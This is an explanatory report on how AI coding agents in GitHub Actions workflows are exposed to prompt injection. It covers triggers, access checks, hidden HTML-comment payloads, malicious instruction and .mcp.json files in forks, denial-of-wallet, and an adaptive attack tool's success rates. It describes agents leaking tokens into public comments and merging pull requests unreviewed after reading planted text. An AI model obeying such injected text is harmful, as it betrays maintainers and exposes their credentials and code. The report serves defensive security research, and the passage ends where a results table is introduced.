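# Attack surface of AI agents in software development platforms and CI automation

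## How an AI agent comes to run in a repository's automation

A repository stores a software project's source code and the history of every change to it. On GitHub, which hosts millions of repositories, anyone with an account can read a public repository's code, report a problem by opening an issue, or propose a change by opening a pull request. Maintainers, the people with permission to change the repository, have long used continuous integration (CI) to build, test and release the software automatically whenever the repository changes. More recently, they have begun to add AI agents to that automation. An agent here is a large language model with access to tools. It takes a task in ordinary language, reads files, runs commands, posts comments, and chooses its next step based on the results. Maintainers use agents to sort incoming issues, review pull requests, repair failing tests and keep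 documentation current.

Such an agent works with the project's own credentials, but much of what it reads comes from people the maintainers don't know, and attackers exploit this combination.

### From a new issue to a running agent

GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI system, runs jobs in response to events such as a push of new code, a new issue, a comment, a pull request or a scheduled time. A maintainer specifies which jobs run on which event in a workflow, a configuration file in the repository. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) describes the structure of a workflow. A workflow has one or more jobs, and each job gets its own runner, a fresh virtual machine or container that GitHub supplies unless the project provides its own machine. A job is a series of steps, each of which either runs shell commands or calls an action, a reusable piece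 of automation that often comes from someone else's repository. An early step in most jobs calls the checkout action, which copies the repository's files onto the runner.

GitHub also issues every job a GITHUB_TOKEN, a credential for acting on the repository. The maintainer can narrow or widen the token's permissions in the workflow file, for example to let one job write to issues and limit another to reading code. Maintainers can also store secrets, such as a key for a paid service or a token for publishing packages, and pass them to the jobs that need them.

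Suppose a project has a workflow that uses an agent to sort new issues, and a stranger opens an issue about a crash. GitHub finds the workflow that lists this event and starts a run without any action from a maintainer. A runner starts up and receives a GITHUB_TOKEN that can write to issues, plus one secret, the API key used to bill calls to the language model. The checkout step copies the code onto the runner. The next step assembles the prompt, the text sent to the model, from the maintainers' instructions (such as "choose labels for this issue") followed by the stranger's title and description, which GitHub inserts at the places the maintainers marked. The model replies with requests to use tools, so the agent searches the code for the function that crashed, perhaps runs a command or two, and looks for older reports of the same fault. Finally, the agent uses the token to add a label and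 post a public comment, and the runner is discarded.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) take the opening example in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* from the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A workflow there passed the title and body of each new issue to Codex, and a second job applied the labels Codex returned. A setting allowed any GitHub user to start the workflow. Wang and colleagues use the term "agentic workflow" for a workflow with an agent in at least one step.

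Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a ready-made action that runs their agent. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, searched GitHub's public code in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI action. The figures count files, and one project may have several. They also include workflows that only a maintainer can start, so they measure use rather than exposure to attack. The search misses projects that call an agent's command-line program directly, a practice Wang and colleagues also found.

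GitHub now has its own product for running agents in a repository's automation, called GitHub Agentic Workflows. It left public preview on 28 October 2026 and is open to every repository on github.com, including those on the free plan, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. A maintainer describes the task in plain English in a text file, and the tool turns the file into an ordinary workflow. By default, the agent has read-only access, and separate jobs with narrow permissions make any changes. These protections do not cover custom jobs or write permissions that a maintainer grants directly, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), so a maintainer can undo much of them.

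### The two pull-request triggers

Issues carry only text. Pull requests carry code as well, and GitHub has two different ways of handling them.

An outsider cannot write to someone else's repository. To propose a change, they make a personal copy, called a fork, edit it, and open a pull request asking the maintainers to merge the edits. The outsider controls everything in that pull request, including the workflow files, which are stored in the repository like any other file. GitHub therefore has to decide whose version of the workflow runs and what credentials it gets.

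With the `pull_request` trigger, GitHub runs the workflow file from a trial merge of the outsider's changes into the project. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that because the outsider may have rewritten this file, the job gets a read-only token and no other secrets, and GitHub may hold the run until a maintainer approves it. The `pull_request_target` trigger responds to the same events, but GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's default branch, its main line of development. Outsiders can't have changed that file, so GitHub gives the job the project's secrets and a token with write access. Maintainers need write access for routine tasks such as labeling an outsider's pull request.

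The reasoning holds as long as the workflow runs nothing from the fork. But many maintainers pick pull_request_target because they want to test the stranger's code with access to secrets, so their workflow fetches the fork's files and runs the project's test command on them. That command reads a build file, which now comes from the stranger, and any commands in the file run with the project's credentials. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and GitHub names it as the root cause of multiple supply-chain compromises, which are attacks that reach a program's users through the way the program is built and delivered.

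Agents give maintainers a new reason to choose the riskier trigger, pull_request_target. An agent needs a key for its model, and that key is a secret, which is unavailable to workflows that run on pull_request from a fork. Google's published workflow for Gemini used pull_request, so Isbarov and colleagues had to change it to pull_request_target in their tests before the agent could review a pull request from a fork. They made this change for their experiment, and it is not part of Google's recommended setup. But a maintainer who wants an agent to review every outside contribution automatically has the same problem, and switching the trigger is the obvious way around it.

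GitHub has tightened pull_request_target several times. It announced the first of these changes in November 2025, in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), with effect from 8 December. Until then, the workflow file came from the branch that the pull request proposed to change, which was chosen by whoever opened the pull request. An attacker could therefore target an old branch that still contained a dangerous workflow, even if the project had fixed it on the main branch. Now the file always comes from the default branch, so fixing it there is enough. GitHub also changed the check on environments, which are named groups of secrets that only certain branches may use. It now checks the branch rule against the reference the run executes on instead of the name of the outsider's branch. In the same announcement, GitHub warned that these workflows still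 start on pull requests from forks and still have access to secrets.

GitHub went further in 2026. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of the checkout action that blocks fetching a fork's code in the most common pwn-request patterns unless the maintainer sets an option with "unsafe" in its name. It planned to extend this restriction to older versions on 16 July, but Andrea Griffiths, who writes a newsletter for developers, reports that it did so on 20 July. In the largest change, public repositories lose the `pull_request_target` trigger from 2 December 2026 unless a policy explicitly allows it, according to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026). Private repositories keep the trigger. GitHub had first set the change for 2 November, and it scheduled two trial outages of two hours each so that maintainers could see what would break.

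These measures give limited protection where agents are involved. The new checkout does not stop a workflow that starts on an issue comment, and the default block covers only one of several triggers that strangers can set off. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) lists issue comments and pull_request_target among the events that people can trigger without write permission. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two security developers at the Python Software Foundation were still warning that a handful of triggers let a stranger start a workflow that might have access to secrets. The agent in the crash example only read an issue, without fetching any of the stranger's code.

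### Script injection and prompt injection

Outsiders' text caused security problems in workflows before workflows ran agents. A maintainer who wants to use a new issue's title in a shell command may put a placeholder in the script. GitHub replaces the placeholder with the title, and nothing in the resulting script marks the part that a stranger wrote. If the title contains the right punctuation, it ends the maintainer's command and begins another, which the runner executes. This attack is called script injection. Maintainers can reliably prevent it because a shell follows a fixed grammar, which lets them keep the title out of the script and pass it as a value that the shell does not interpret.

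Prompt injection begins with the same substitution, except that the text lands in a prompt. It means placing text in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows whoever wrote the text instead of its operator. The text needs no punctuation tricks or valid code, because the model takes instructions in ordinary language. A sentence in a bug report that asks the agent to do something else has the same form as the maintainers' sentence asking it to choose a label. Wang and colleagues write that script injection requires syntactic control over an interpreter, while prompt injection relies on semantic influence over an agent.

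ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about the problem for years, on the underlying reason. Language models cannot reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight to give it, because everything reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, or small units of text. A workflow author can put the issue between markers and tell the model to treat it as data. This may help, but nothing enforces the request the way a shell's grammar enforces the boundary of a variable.

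Prompt injection is less certain to work. A flaw in a shell script can be exploited every time, whereas a model may not follow a planted instruction. Isbarov and colleagues write that the leading models increasingly resist instructions in the body of an issue or pull request; the most consequential attacks in their experiments came through project files that the agent loads as guidance. This resistance makes a single attempt less likely to succeed, but an outsider can open another issue and try again.

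Prompt injection also weakens GitHub's reason for considering the pull_request_target trigger safe by default, which is that only trusted code runs. When the trusted code is an agent, it runs as the maintainers wrote it, but its actions depend on text written by strangers.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

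The agent that handled the crash report had access to private data, read untrusted content and could send data out. The private data was mainly the credentials on the runner, the GITHUB_TOKEN and the key for the model, since anyone can already read the source code in a public repository. The untrusted content was the title and body of the issue. For an agent that reviews pull requests, it would also include the changed files. The agent could send data out by posting a comment. An attacker who gets a credential into a public comment can read it by reloading the page and needs no server to receive it. Where the runner has open network access, the agent could also send data out in any web request.

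The trifecta is hard to break up here because the job requires it. An agent must read an issue to sort it, and must post the result for anyone to use it. The credentials can be restricted the most, since labelling an issue takes very little authority and maintainers often grant more than the task needs.

Isbarov and colleagues claim too much when they apply Willison's idea to CI and call the combination the precondition for prompt injection attacks. Willison was writing about stolen data, and a CI agent can do harm without letting any data out. The results that Isbarov and colleagues list include the approval of a malicious pull request and a backdoor in the project's build configuration. For either of those, the attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted text and has permission to change something, so blocking every channel by which a secret could leave would not prevent them.

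### What the outsider can do

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can and cannot do, against which people can judge a defence. In the one that matters most here, the attacker is an outsider with an ordinary GitHub account who can open issues, write comments and send pull requests from a fork. Isbarov and colleagues specify that this attacker cannot push to the main branch, cannot read secrets and has no administrator rights. Wang and colleagues assume nearly the same attacker, but also include contributors with low privileges and specify that the attacker cannot edit the workflow files or the repository's settings.

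Both groups assume that nobody has broken into GitHub, the runner or the model provider. Wang and colleagues also assume that no attacker controls a maintainer's account, and they exclude attacks that escape from a sandbox, which limits what a program can access on its machine. If the agent runs in a sandbox, the attacker can do only what the sandbox permits.

*GitInject* also considers only workflows that start without a maintainer's approval. If every run required approval, the maintainer could stop any attack the paper describes by refusing, but that contribution would then lose the automatic service. If the maintainer approved, the exposure would be the same as before, because approval doesn't change what the agent reads or holds. To recognise the attack, the maintainer would have to read the contribution first, which is part of the work the agent was meant to save.

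An outsider of this kind attacks by sending text and files that the project has invited the public to submit, without using a stolen password or exploiting a flaw in GitHub's software. Everything the attack achieves relies on permissions that the maintainers gave to the workflow.

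## How an outsider's text reaches the agent

An outsider's text can steer an agent only if the agent runs and then reads it. Maintainers focus mostly on controlling who can start the agent. They set an access check, which determines whose issue, comment or pull request may start it. The check usually covers only the account that triggered the event, regardless of who wrote the text the agent then reads.

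### Who can start the agent

Some ready-made actions have a built-in access check. The workflow still starts when an issue arrives, but the action stops before calling the model if the account that caused the event lacks write permission. Anthropic's Claude Code action and OpenAI's Codex action both do this by default. With most other actions, maintainers have to write a condition into the workflow file. They can list permitted usernames, require a label that outsiders cannot add, or test the author association, a GitHub field that records whether someone is, for example, the repository's owner, a member of its organisation or a stranger.

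Few AI-assisted actions have a built-in setting for who may call them. Wang and colleagues found one in only 21 of the 1,033 actions they had collected as AI-assisted. About 300 of the 1,033 turned out not to use a language model, but even if all 21 are among the rest, the share is below 3%. Of the ten most widely used actions, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's have the setting. Google's Gemini action leaves the check to the workflow, so a maintainer who switches to it from Anthropic's could lose the check without noticing.

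A write-permission check also stops a triage agent from handling strangers' issues, which is its purpose. Both companies therefore provide a setting that lists extra users to admit, and an asterisk in it admits everyone. *PromptPwnd*, Daelman's December 2025 disclosure for the security company Aikido, calls the Claude version of this setting extremely dangerous. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger a workflow with the asterisk could almost always extract a privileged GITHUB_TOKEN. The Codex action also gives up administrator rights on the runner by default, and Daelman considers a Codex workflow vulnerable only if the maintainer has disabled both this protection and the permission check.

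Isbarov and colleagues report that Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues contained the asterisk. Tenki, which sells an AI code reviewer, reports that projects copied the example even though Anthropic's documentation warned about the setting. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*, attackers could use such a configuration to steal GitHub tokens and then gain further privileges by chaining workflows together.

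The check can also contain a mistake. Projects want some automated accounts, such as those that update dependencies, to be able to start the agent. Tenki reports that the Claude Code action once recognised these accounts by name alone, admitting any with the ending GitHub gives to apps. But any GitHub user can register an app. Only one of the action's two modes then checked that a human had triggered the event. eSecurity Planet reports that Anthropic rated vulnerabilities in the action 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and that attackers had exploited some variants before the public disclosure.

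Sometimes a workflow blocks outsiders more or less by accident. Isbarov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, and it proposed one on a workflow in which an agent repairs failed builds. Text in a failing test's error message would reach the agent and make it move a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. The agent never started when the attack came from an outsider's fork, because the workflow checks a field listing the related pull requests, and GitHub leaves that field empty for forks. Someone who read only the workflow file would have misjudged the exposure.

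### When a maintainer starts the agent

*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu et al., 2026) distinguishes direct triggering, where the outsider's own issue or comment starts the agent, from indirect triggering, where someone with permission starts it on the outsider's text. In the indirect case, a maintainer might read a bug report, find it reasonable, and post a comment asking the agent to fix the bug. The access check correctly passes because the maintainer has write permission, and the agent then reads a bug report written by someone without that permission.

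In one GitInject experiment, a workflow started the coding agent Cline whenever anyone mentioned it in a comment, and passed it the text of the issue. Isbarov and colleagues wrote an issue that looked like a routine diagnostic request and got the agent, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, to publish a list of the owner's private repositories. They recommend allowing only members and owners to call the agent. This stops outsiders from calling it directly, but the agent still receives an outsider's text when a member calls it on that outsider's issue.

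With indirect triggering, then, the project's safety depends on the maintainer judging the text correctly before starting the agent. Fendley and colleagues describe how an outsider can defeat that judgment by hiding part of the text or by changing it after the maintainer has reviewed it.

Hidden text works because GitHub's formatted pages leave out some of what people type, such as HTML comments (notes in a page's source), while most agents receive the unformatted original. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes an issue with hidden text from July 2026 in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. A maintainer who opened it would have seen an ordinary report about API keys with special characters. The hidden text addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by its role, invented a maintenance mode, and told the agent to copy the workflow's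 token, in disguised form, to a place from which a later step might publish it.

Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text of this kind and found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half of the attacks were aimed at a project's own triage, review or CI agent, and one in five named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned from the project's public workflow file. The count leaves out any attack written in plain view. Microsoft (2026) also reports prompt injection attempts in public repositories, which led its researchers to begin studying the Claude Code action.

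Maintainers can't treat hidden text alone as a warning sign, because much of it is innocent. After Nakibly and Babo filtered out the markers that known tools leave behind, 3.4% of all items still contained hidden text, mostly notes to human editors and leftovers from other tools. Of the hidden text addressed to AI systems, two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents, for example by recording which agent has claimed a task. Outsiders can exploit this practice, since anyone who can comment can write a marker in the same format. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval or a bypassed check. An agent that trusts such a marker without verifying its author would accept a forged one.

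Many workflows fetch an issue or branch when the agent runs, so an outsider can edit their own comment or fork after the maintainer's decision but before the agent reads it. Developers know this kind of flaw from other settings as "time of check to time of use". The obvious remedy is to ignore anything newer than the maintainer's decision.

The Claude Code action had a cutoff of this sort, but CodeAnt found a way around it, which it describes in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*. A collaborator with GitHub's triage role can manage issues but cannot change code or start Claude. According to CodeAnt, such a person could wait for a maintainer to authorise a run and then move the cutoff forward, so that the run accepted text written after the authorisation. The run could edit files and push changes. Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity, at 7.5 out of 10. A complete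 stranger could not exploit it, because the attacker needs a role in the project.

A maintainer may also start the agent to avoid reading the contribution. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a test in which a user asked an agent to review a pull request and merge it. A crafted description led Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to merge the change without examining its code. The description imitated the record of a completed review, so it gave the agent false information about what it had already done rather than an order it could recognise and refuse. This was possible because an agent receives the results of its own tools in the same stream of text as the outsider's description, with only textual markers between them.

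### Running up the bill

An outsider who triggers the agent can do some damage even if the agent refuses every harmful request. Each run costs the project money, and in a denial-of-wallet attack the outsider tries only to make the runs expensive. Isbarov and colleagues filled a pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asked for a long answer. The attack succeeded against all four agents they tested, including with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had refused every other injected pull-request text. The request doesn't conflict with the agent's task because it only adds work.

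The costs are modest. With Claude Opus 4.7, at the prices Isbarov and colleagues used, reading the full description once (about 22,100 tokens) costs 11 cents and writing a 32,000-token answer costs 80 cents. The Claude Code action resends the whole conversation to the model at each step the agent takes, which brings the total to $1.11. A refusal still costs 32 cents, because the model has to read the text before refusing. Isbarov and colleagues project that a hundred such pull requests would cost the project between $32 and $111 and use 400 minutes of runner time. They did not run such a campaign, and GitHub might throttle an account that did.

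These sums hardly matter to a company but could matter to a volunteer project, and the attacker pays nothing. If the project caps its spending, the attacker can use up the budget and leave everyone without the service. The workflow can't lower GitHub's limit on the length of a description. A maintainer can restrict the agent to known authors or add a step that rejects oversized text before it reaches the model. The second option also turns away some large but genuine pull requests.

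Isbarov and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that an outsider could get the model provider to suspend the project's key by submitting material that breaks the provider's content rules. They rate the threat as low, partly because maintainers would see the pull requests and could replace the key.

### From the issue form to the prompt

Once the agent runs, an outsider's text can enter its prompt in several ways. Maintainers usually insert the title and body of an issue or pull request deliberately, through placeholders. Some workflows paste in GitHub's entire record of the event, including fields the task doesn't need. Fendley and colleagues list the fields an outsider controls, including branch names, file names, commit messages, the name of a commit's author, and the description of the outsider's fork. Maintainers may not realize that someone could write instructions in a file name.

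Passing an issue's title as a value, the standard fix for script injection, doesn't help here because the model still reads the title in its prompt. Removing the placeholders doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent given only the issue's number will look up the issue with its own tools. Daelman found that workflows using Claude could leak their token this way too.

PromptPwnd was an early public demonstration of the consequences. Daelman describes a pattern that Aikido had found in GitHub and GitLab workflows, in which maintainers put outsiders' text into an agent's prompt and give the agent powerful credentials and tools that can change the repository. The affected tools were Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's AI Inference. AI Inference mostly just returns a model's answer, but it has an option that lets the model act on GitHub with the workflow's token.

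Aikido's main example was the workflow that sorted new issues for Google's Gemini CLI project. The maintainers had followed the advice on script injection and passed the issue's title and body as values. They had also limited the agent's shell to four commands, one for printing text and three for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. But the runner held keys for Gemini and Google Cloud, and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could write to issues and pull requests. Aikido made a private copy of the repository with test credentials and opened an issue that combined a complaint about a login button with text written to look like further instructions from the project. The agent followed those instructions and used its permitted editing command to write credentials into the body of the issue, where anyone could have read them if this had happened in the public repository.

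Google fixed its repository within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido claims that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, but it names none of them and sells a scanner for the flaw. Aikido's Daelman writes that only some of the workflows had confirmed exploit paths and that some required a collaborator's permissions to exploit. The Gemini case is much better evidence than the company count because Aikido published the mechanism and Google fixed it.

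After that fix, Fendley and colleagues hijacked a workflow in 2026 that used Google's official Gemini action, which other projects install. This workflow had more protection. It placed the outsider's text under a separate heading with a warning that the content was untrusted, Gemini CLI added its own safety rules, and an allowlist limited the shell to commands such as those for displaying and searching files. The agent still disclosed credentials in a comment. Google fixed this flaw too and paid a bounty for the report.

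### Whether better models solve the problem

Who can start the agent and what text reaches it would matter much less if the model reliably refused instructions from strangers. Recent models do refuse more often. In *GitInject*, Isbarov and colleagues placed instructions in issue and pull-request text, and six of nine models resisted all of them, leaving aside denial of wallet. A fake notice about an internal audit led the other three, GPT-4o mini and two of Google's smaller Flash models, to overlook a security flaw in a pull request. To test whether resistance depended on the exact wording, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted all twenty.

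Real attacks have been little more successful in tests. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks they had found against five models, which acted as the targeted agents but were not connected to live projects. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks. When the researchers removed the HTML comments first, no model carried out any.

These experiments used text written in advance. Fendley and colleagues built a program, JAW, that keeps revising its text based on how far each attempt gets. It analyzes a workflow and tries the text on a private copy with fake secrets. They tested JAW on three actions, each with three models, and allowed ten attempts in each of three trials. It succeeded with all nine combinations of action and model. The table gives the average number of attempts it needed, first to get the model to make a dangerous tool call and then to complete the attack.

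| Action | Model | Attempts until the model complied | Attempts until the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | Qwen 3 Max | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen Code | Qwen 3 32B | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen Code | Qwen 3 8B | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| ask-bonk | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| ask-bonk | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| ask-bonk | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3 | 6.0 |
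| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.0 | 2.3 |

JAW needed very few of its attempts to overcome the models' own resistance. It used most of them to get past restrictions in the surrounding software, such as limits on which commands the agent could run. Fendley and colleagues ran two simpler automated methods for comparison, and neither got past those restrictions in the Qwen and Gemini actions. In ask-bonk, which has hardly any such restrictions, one of the two methods succeeded with all three models and needed fewer attempts than JAW with two of them.

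The age of the models explains part of the difference between JAW's success and the failures in *GitInject*. The newest models in JAW's nine combinations are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while *GitInject* also covers newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. But age can't explain all of it, because some models appear in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all the fixed texts and their paraphrases, but JAW got through to it in five attempts on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, running in Google's action, refused a fixed text in a pull request that asked for the project's Gemini key, yet JAW extracted credentials through the same action and model. The two groups may have used different versions and settings, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a model's refusal of one text is poor evidence that it will refuse the next, especially if an attacker has revised the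 text after seeing the refusal.

The software around the model also affects the result. Isbarov and colleagues sent Claude Code the same request for a token on three platforms. When they put the request in a pull request's description, it failed in all five runs on both GitHub and GitLab but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They suspect that their Hugging Face setup gave the description the same standing as the project's own instructions, but they did not check this. They also note that five runs are limited evidence. An attack that fails all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

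There is less evidence about how newer models respond to attackers who adapt. Fendley and colleagues list some of the public workflows that JAW hijacked, and two of them used more recent models than those in the table. One ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a repository of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The other ran Codex 5.3 in Streamlit, a toolkit for building web apps. The Claude workflow had warnings in the prompt and restrictions on the agent's tools. Fendley and colleagues do not give the number of attempts for either workflow, so nobody can tell from these cases whether the newer models were harder to persuade.

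*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with human attackers, a public competition run with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, across 41 scenarios that included agents working in code repositories and reviewing pull requests. An attack generally counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and kept any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The link between a model's capability and its resistance was weak, so a project can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

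These rates don't translate directly to a project on GitHub. The competitors could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that most real attackers know less. Most models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off. But the competitors had to hide the attack, which made success harder than it would be for someone stealing a credential from a workflow, who succeeds once the credential appears in a public comment.

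Even the lowest success rate is hard to rely on as protection when attempts take little effort. At 0.5%, about one attempt in 200 succeeds, and successes in the competition kept accumulating steadily as people tried more texts. Two hundred strange issues would alert most maintainers, but anyone can read a public repository's workflow file, so an attacker can test texts on a private copy, as JAW did, and post only the one that worked.

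Projects also don't always run their agents on the most resistant model available. Two of the hijacked workflows that Fendley and colleagues list used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that JAW needed only three attempts to exploit in the ask-bonk tests. An agent that reads every new issue makes many model calls, which gives maintainers a reason to choose a cheap model.

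## Instruction files taken from the branch under review

A pull request contains files as well as a description, and coding agents read files with certain names as instructions. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, Codex for AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI for GEMINI.md. Maintainers use these files to tell the agent how to run the tests, which coding style to follow and what to look for in a review. Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, recommends putting review criteria in CLAUDE.md and keeping the file concise, since Claude reads it on every run.

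An outsider can't edit the project's copy of the instruction file. But an agent reviewing a pull request often works in a folder containing the outsider's version of the project, and it may load the instruction file it finds there.

### From a fork to the agent's guidance

Suppose a project has an agent review every pull request. An outsider forks the repository, makes a small, plausible code change, and adds an instruction file. Opening the pull request starts the workflow, whose checkout step copies the project's files into the workspace, the folder on the runner where the agent will work. On the `pull_request` trigger, these files come from the trial merge, so the outsider's file ends up where the maintainers' instruction file would be. If the project already has an instruction file and the outsider edits it, the workspace gets the version with those edits.

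The workflow then starts the agent's command-line program, which looks for instruction files and adds their contents to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives. Isbarov and colleagues describe how the three big providers' tools do this. Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, and Codex walks the directory tree and loads AGENTS.md. Anthropic's action instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. Any instructions the outsider put in these files are therefore in the model's context before the agent reviews the outsider's code.

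The agent treats an instruction file's name and location as proof that the repository's owners wrote it, although anyone who opens a pull request can supply a file with that name in that location. The attack works even when every component behaves as designed, because the checkout step copies the requested version and the agent loads the file from the expected path.

### How the context marks trust

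The same words may have more effect in an instruction file than in a pull request's description, because the harness can present the two differently to the model. The harness is the software that collects text from various sources, passes it to the model and runs the model's tool calls.

Model providers let a harness label each part of the context with a role. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's five roles from most to least trusted: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Providers train their models to follow the higher role when instructions conflict. This is a defence against prompt injection, since text that a tool fetches from a web page has a low role and should not override the operator.

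The defence depends on the harness giving each source the right role. Li and colleagues examined 12 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and found no uniform practice for assigning roles. Isbarov and colleagues use a simpler division into two levels of trust. In their account, a pull request's description reaches the model at the user's level, as part of the task, while an instruction file reaches it at the operator's level, as guidance on how to do the task. The model therefore treats a request that an outsider puts in the file as if it came from the owners.

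### Why the safer trigger leaves a gap

The usual advice for handling strangers' pull requests is to use `pull_request` instead of `pull_request_target`, so that the outsider's code never runs with the project's secrets or write access. Under either trigger, however, an instruction file can change the behaviour of an agent that the maintainers chose to run, even though the file contains no code that the runner executes. Isbarov and colleagues conclude that `pull_request` gives weaker protection than maintainers expect against attacks that mislead the reviewing agent or steal the GITHUB_TOKEN. Stealing the model's API key from a run on a fork still requires `pull_request_target`.

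Isbarov and colleagues' conclusion needs a qualification for public repositories, where a `pull_request` run from a fork gets no key for the model. Anthropic notes that its example review workflow therefore runs only on pull requests from branches in the same repository, which outsiders can't create. The GITHUB_TOKEN in a fork run is also read-only, so an attacker who stole it could do less with it. Isbarov and colleagues tested the Claude and Codex workflows under `pull_request` but do not explain how those runs got a key. Their results show what an agent does once it is running on an outsider's files, but not that an outsider can start such a run in a public repository with this trigger and GitHub's normal restrictions.

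The attack is possible when the agent gets its key another way and still works on the outsider's files. A maintainer might use `pull_request_target` and fetch the fork, although GitHub's newer checkout action now blocks the most common ways of doing that. A maintainer might also start the agent by commenting on the pull request, which passes the access check and gives the workflow its secrets. Or a review service might supply its own model, so the project doesn't need to store a key.

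### Which branch supplies the settings

Anthropic's action has already had this kind of vulnerability with a different file. Claude Code reads a file called .mcp.json, which lists MCP servers, programs that give the agent extra tools. According to Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), the action checked out the pull request's branch, which put the agent's working folder under the attacker's control, and enabled every MCP server that the project's files listed. An outsider could therefore run code on the runner by adding a malicious .mcp.json. The harness acted on the file before the model could evaluate it, so the attack didn't depend on manipulating the model.

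OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10. An attacker could steal the secrets available to the workflow, but only if a privileged user or an automatic trigger started the action on the pull request. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.74 by restoring .mcp.json and the .claude folder from the base branch, the branch the pull request would change, before Claude Code starts. Projects that refer to the action by a general label such as "v1" got the fix automatically, according to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026). Neither entry mentions CLAUDE.md, so it is unclear from them which branch supplies that file.

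GitHub made the opposite choice for its own reviewing agent, Copilot code review. In July 2026, it announced that the agent would read custom instructions, including AGENTS.md, from the head branch, which contains the proposed changes, instead of the base branch (GitHub, 2026). In the same update, Copilot began to read CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. GitHub wanted maintainers to be able to test new instructions in a pull request before merging them. That is useful when the pull request comes from a colleague, but GitHub documents no exception for pull requests from forks.

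Other settings limit the damage. Copilot's reviews are comments by default and don't count towards the approvals a project requires, though maintainers can allow Copilot to approve changes. The July update also put the reviewer behind a firewall by default, except on runners the project supplies. *GitInject* did not test Copilot, so its results can't show how easily an outsider's file would mislead it.

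### The attack in live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test attacks on real GitHub Actions runs. For each run, GitInject creates a temporary public repository, installs a workflow and its secrets, and opens an issue or pull request containing the attack. It waits for the workflow to finish, records what happened and deletes the repository. Earlier test suites mostly simulated the agent's tools, so they could not reproduce details such as the files GitHub's checkout step leaves on a runner.

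The researchers tried 11 named attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each attack five times with each model they chose for it. Some attacks suited several workflows, so there were 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 of these succeeded with at least one model. A program checked for any trace an attack left in the repository, such as a token in a comment. When success meant that the agent missed a flaw in the code, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the agent's review, and the researchers checked every reported verdict themselves.

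The researchers tested two attacks through an instruction file for each of the three big providers. One made the agent disclose a credential, and the other made a reviewing agent overlook a security flaw. The table compares these with attacks through the text of issues and pull requests. It leaves out denial of wallet and the tests on Cline.

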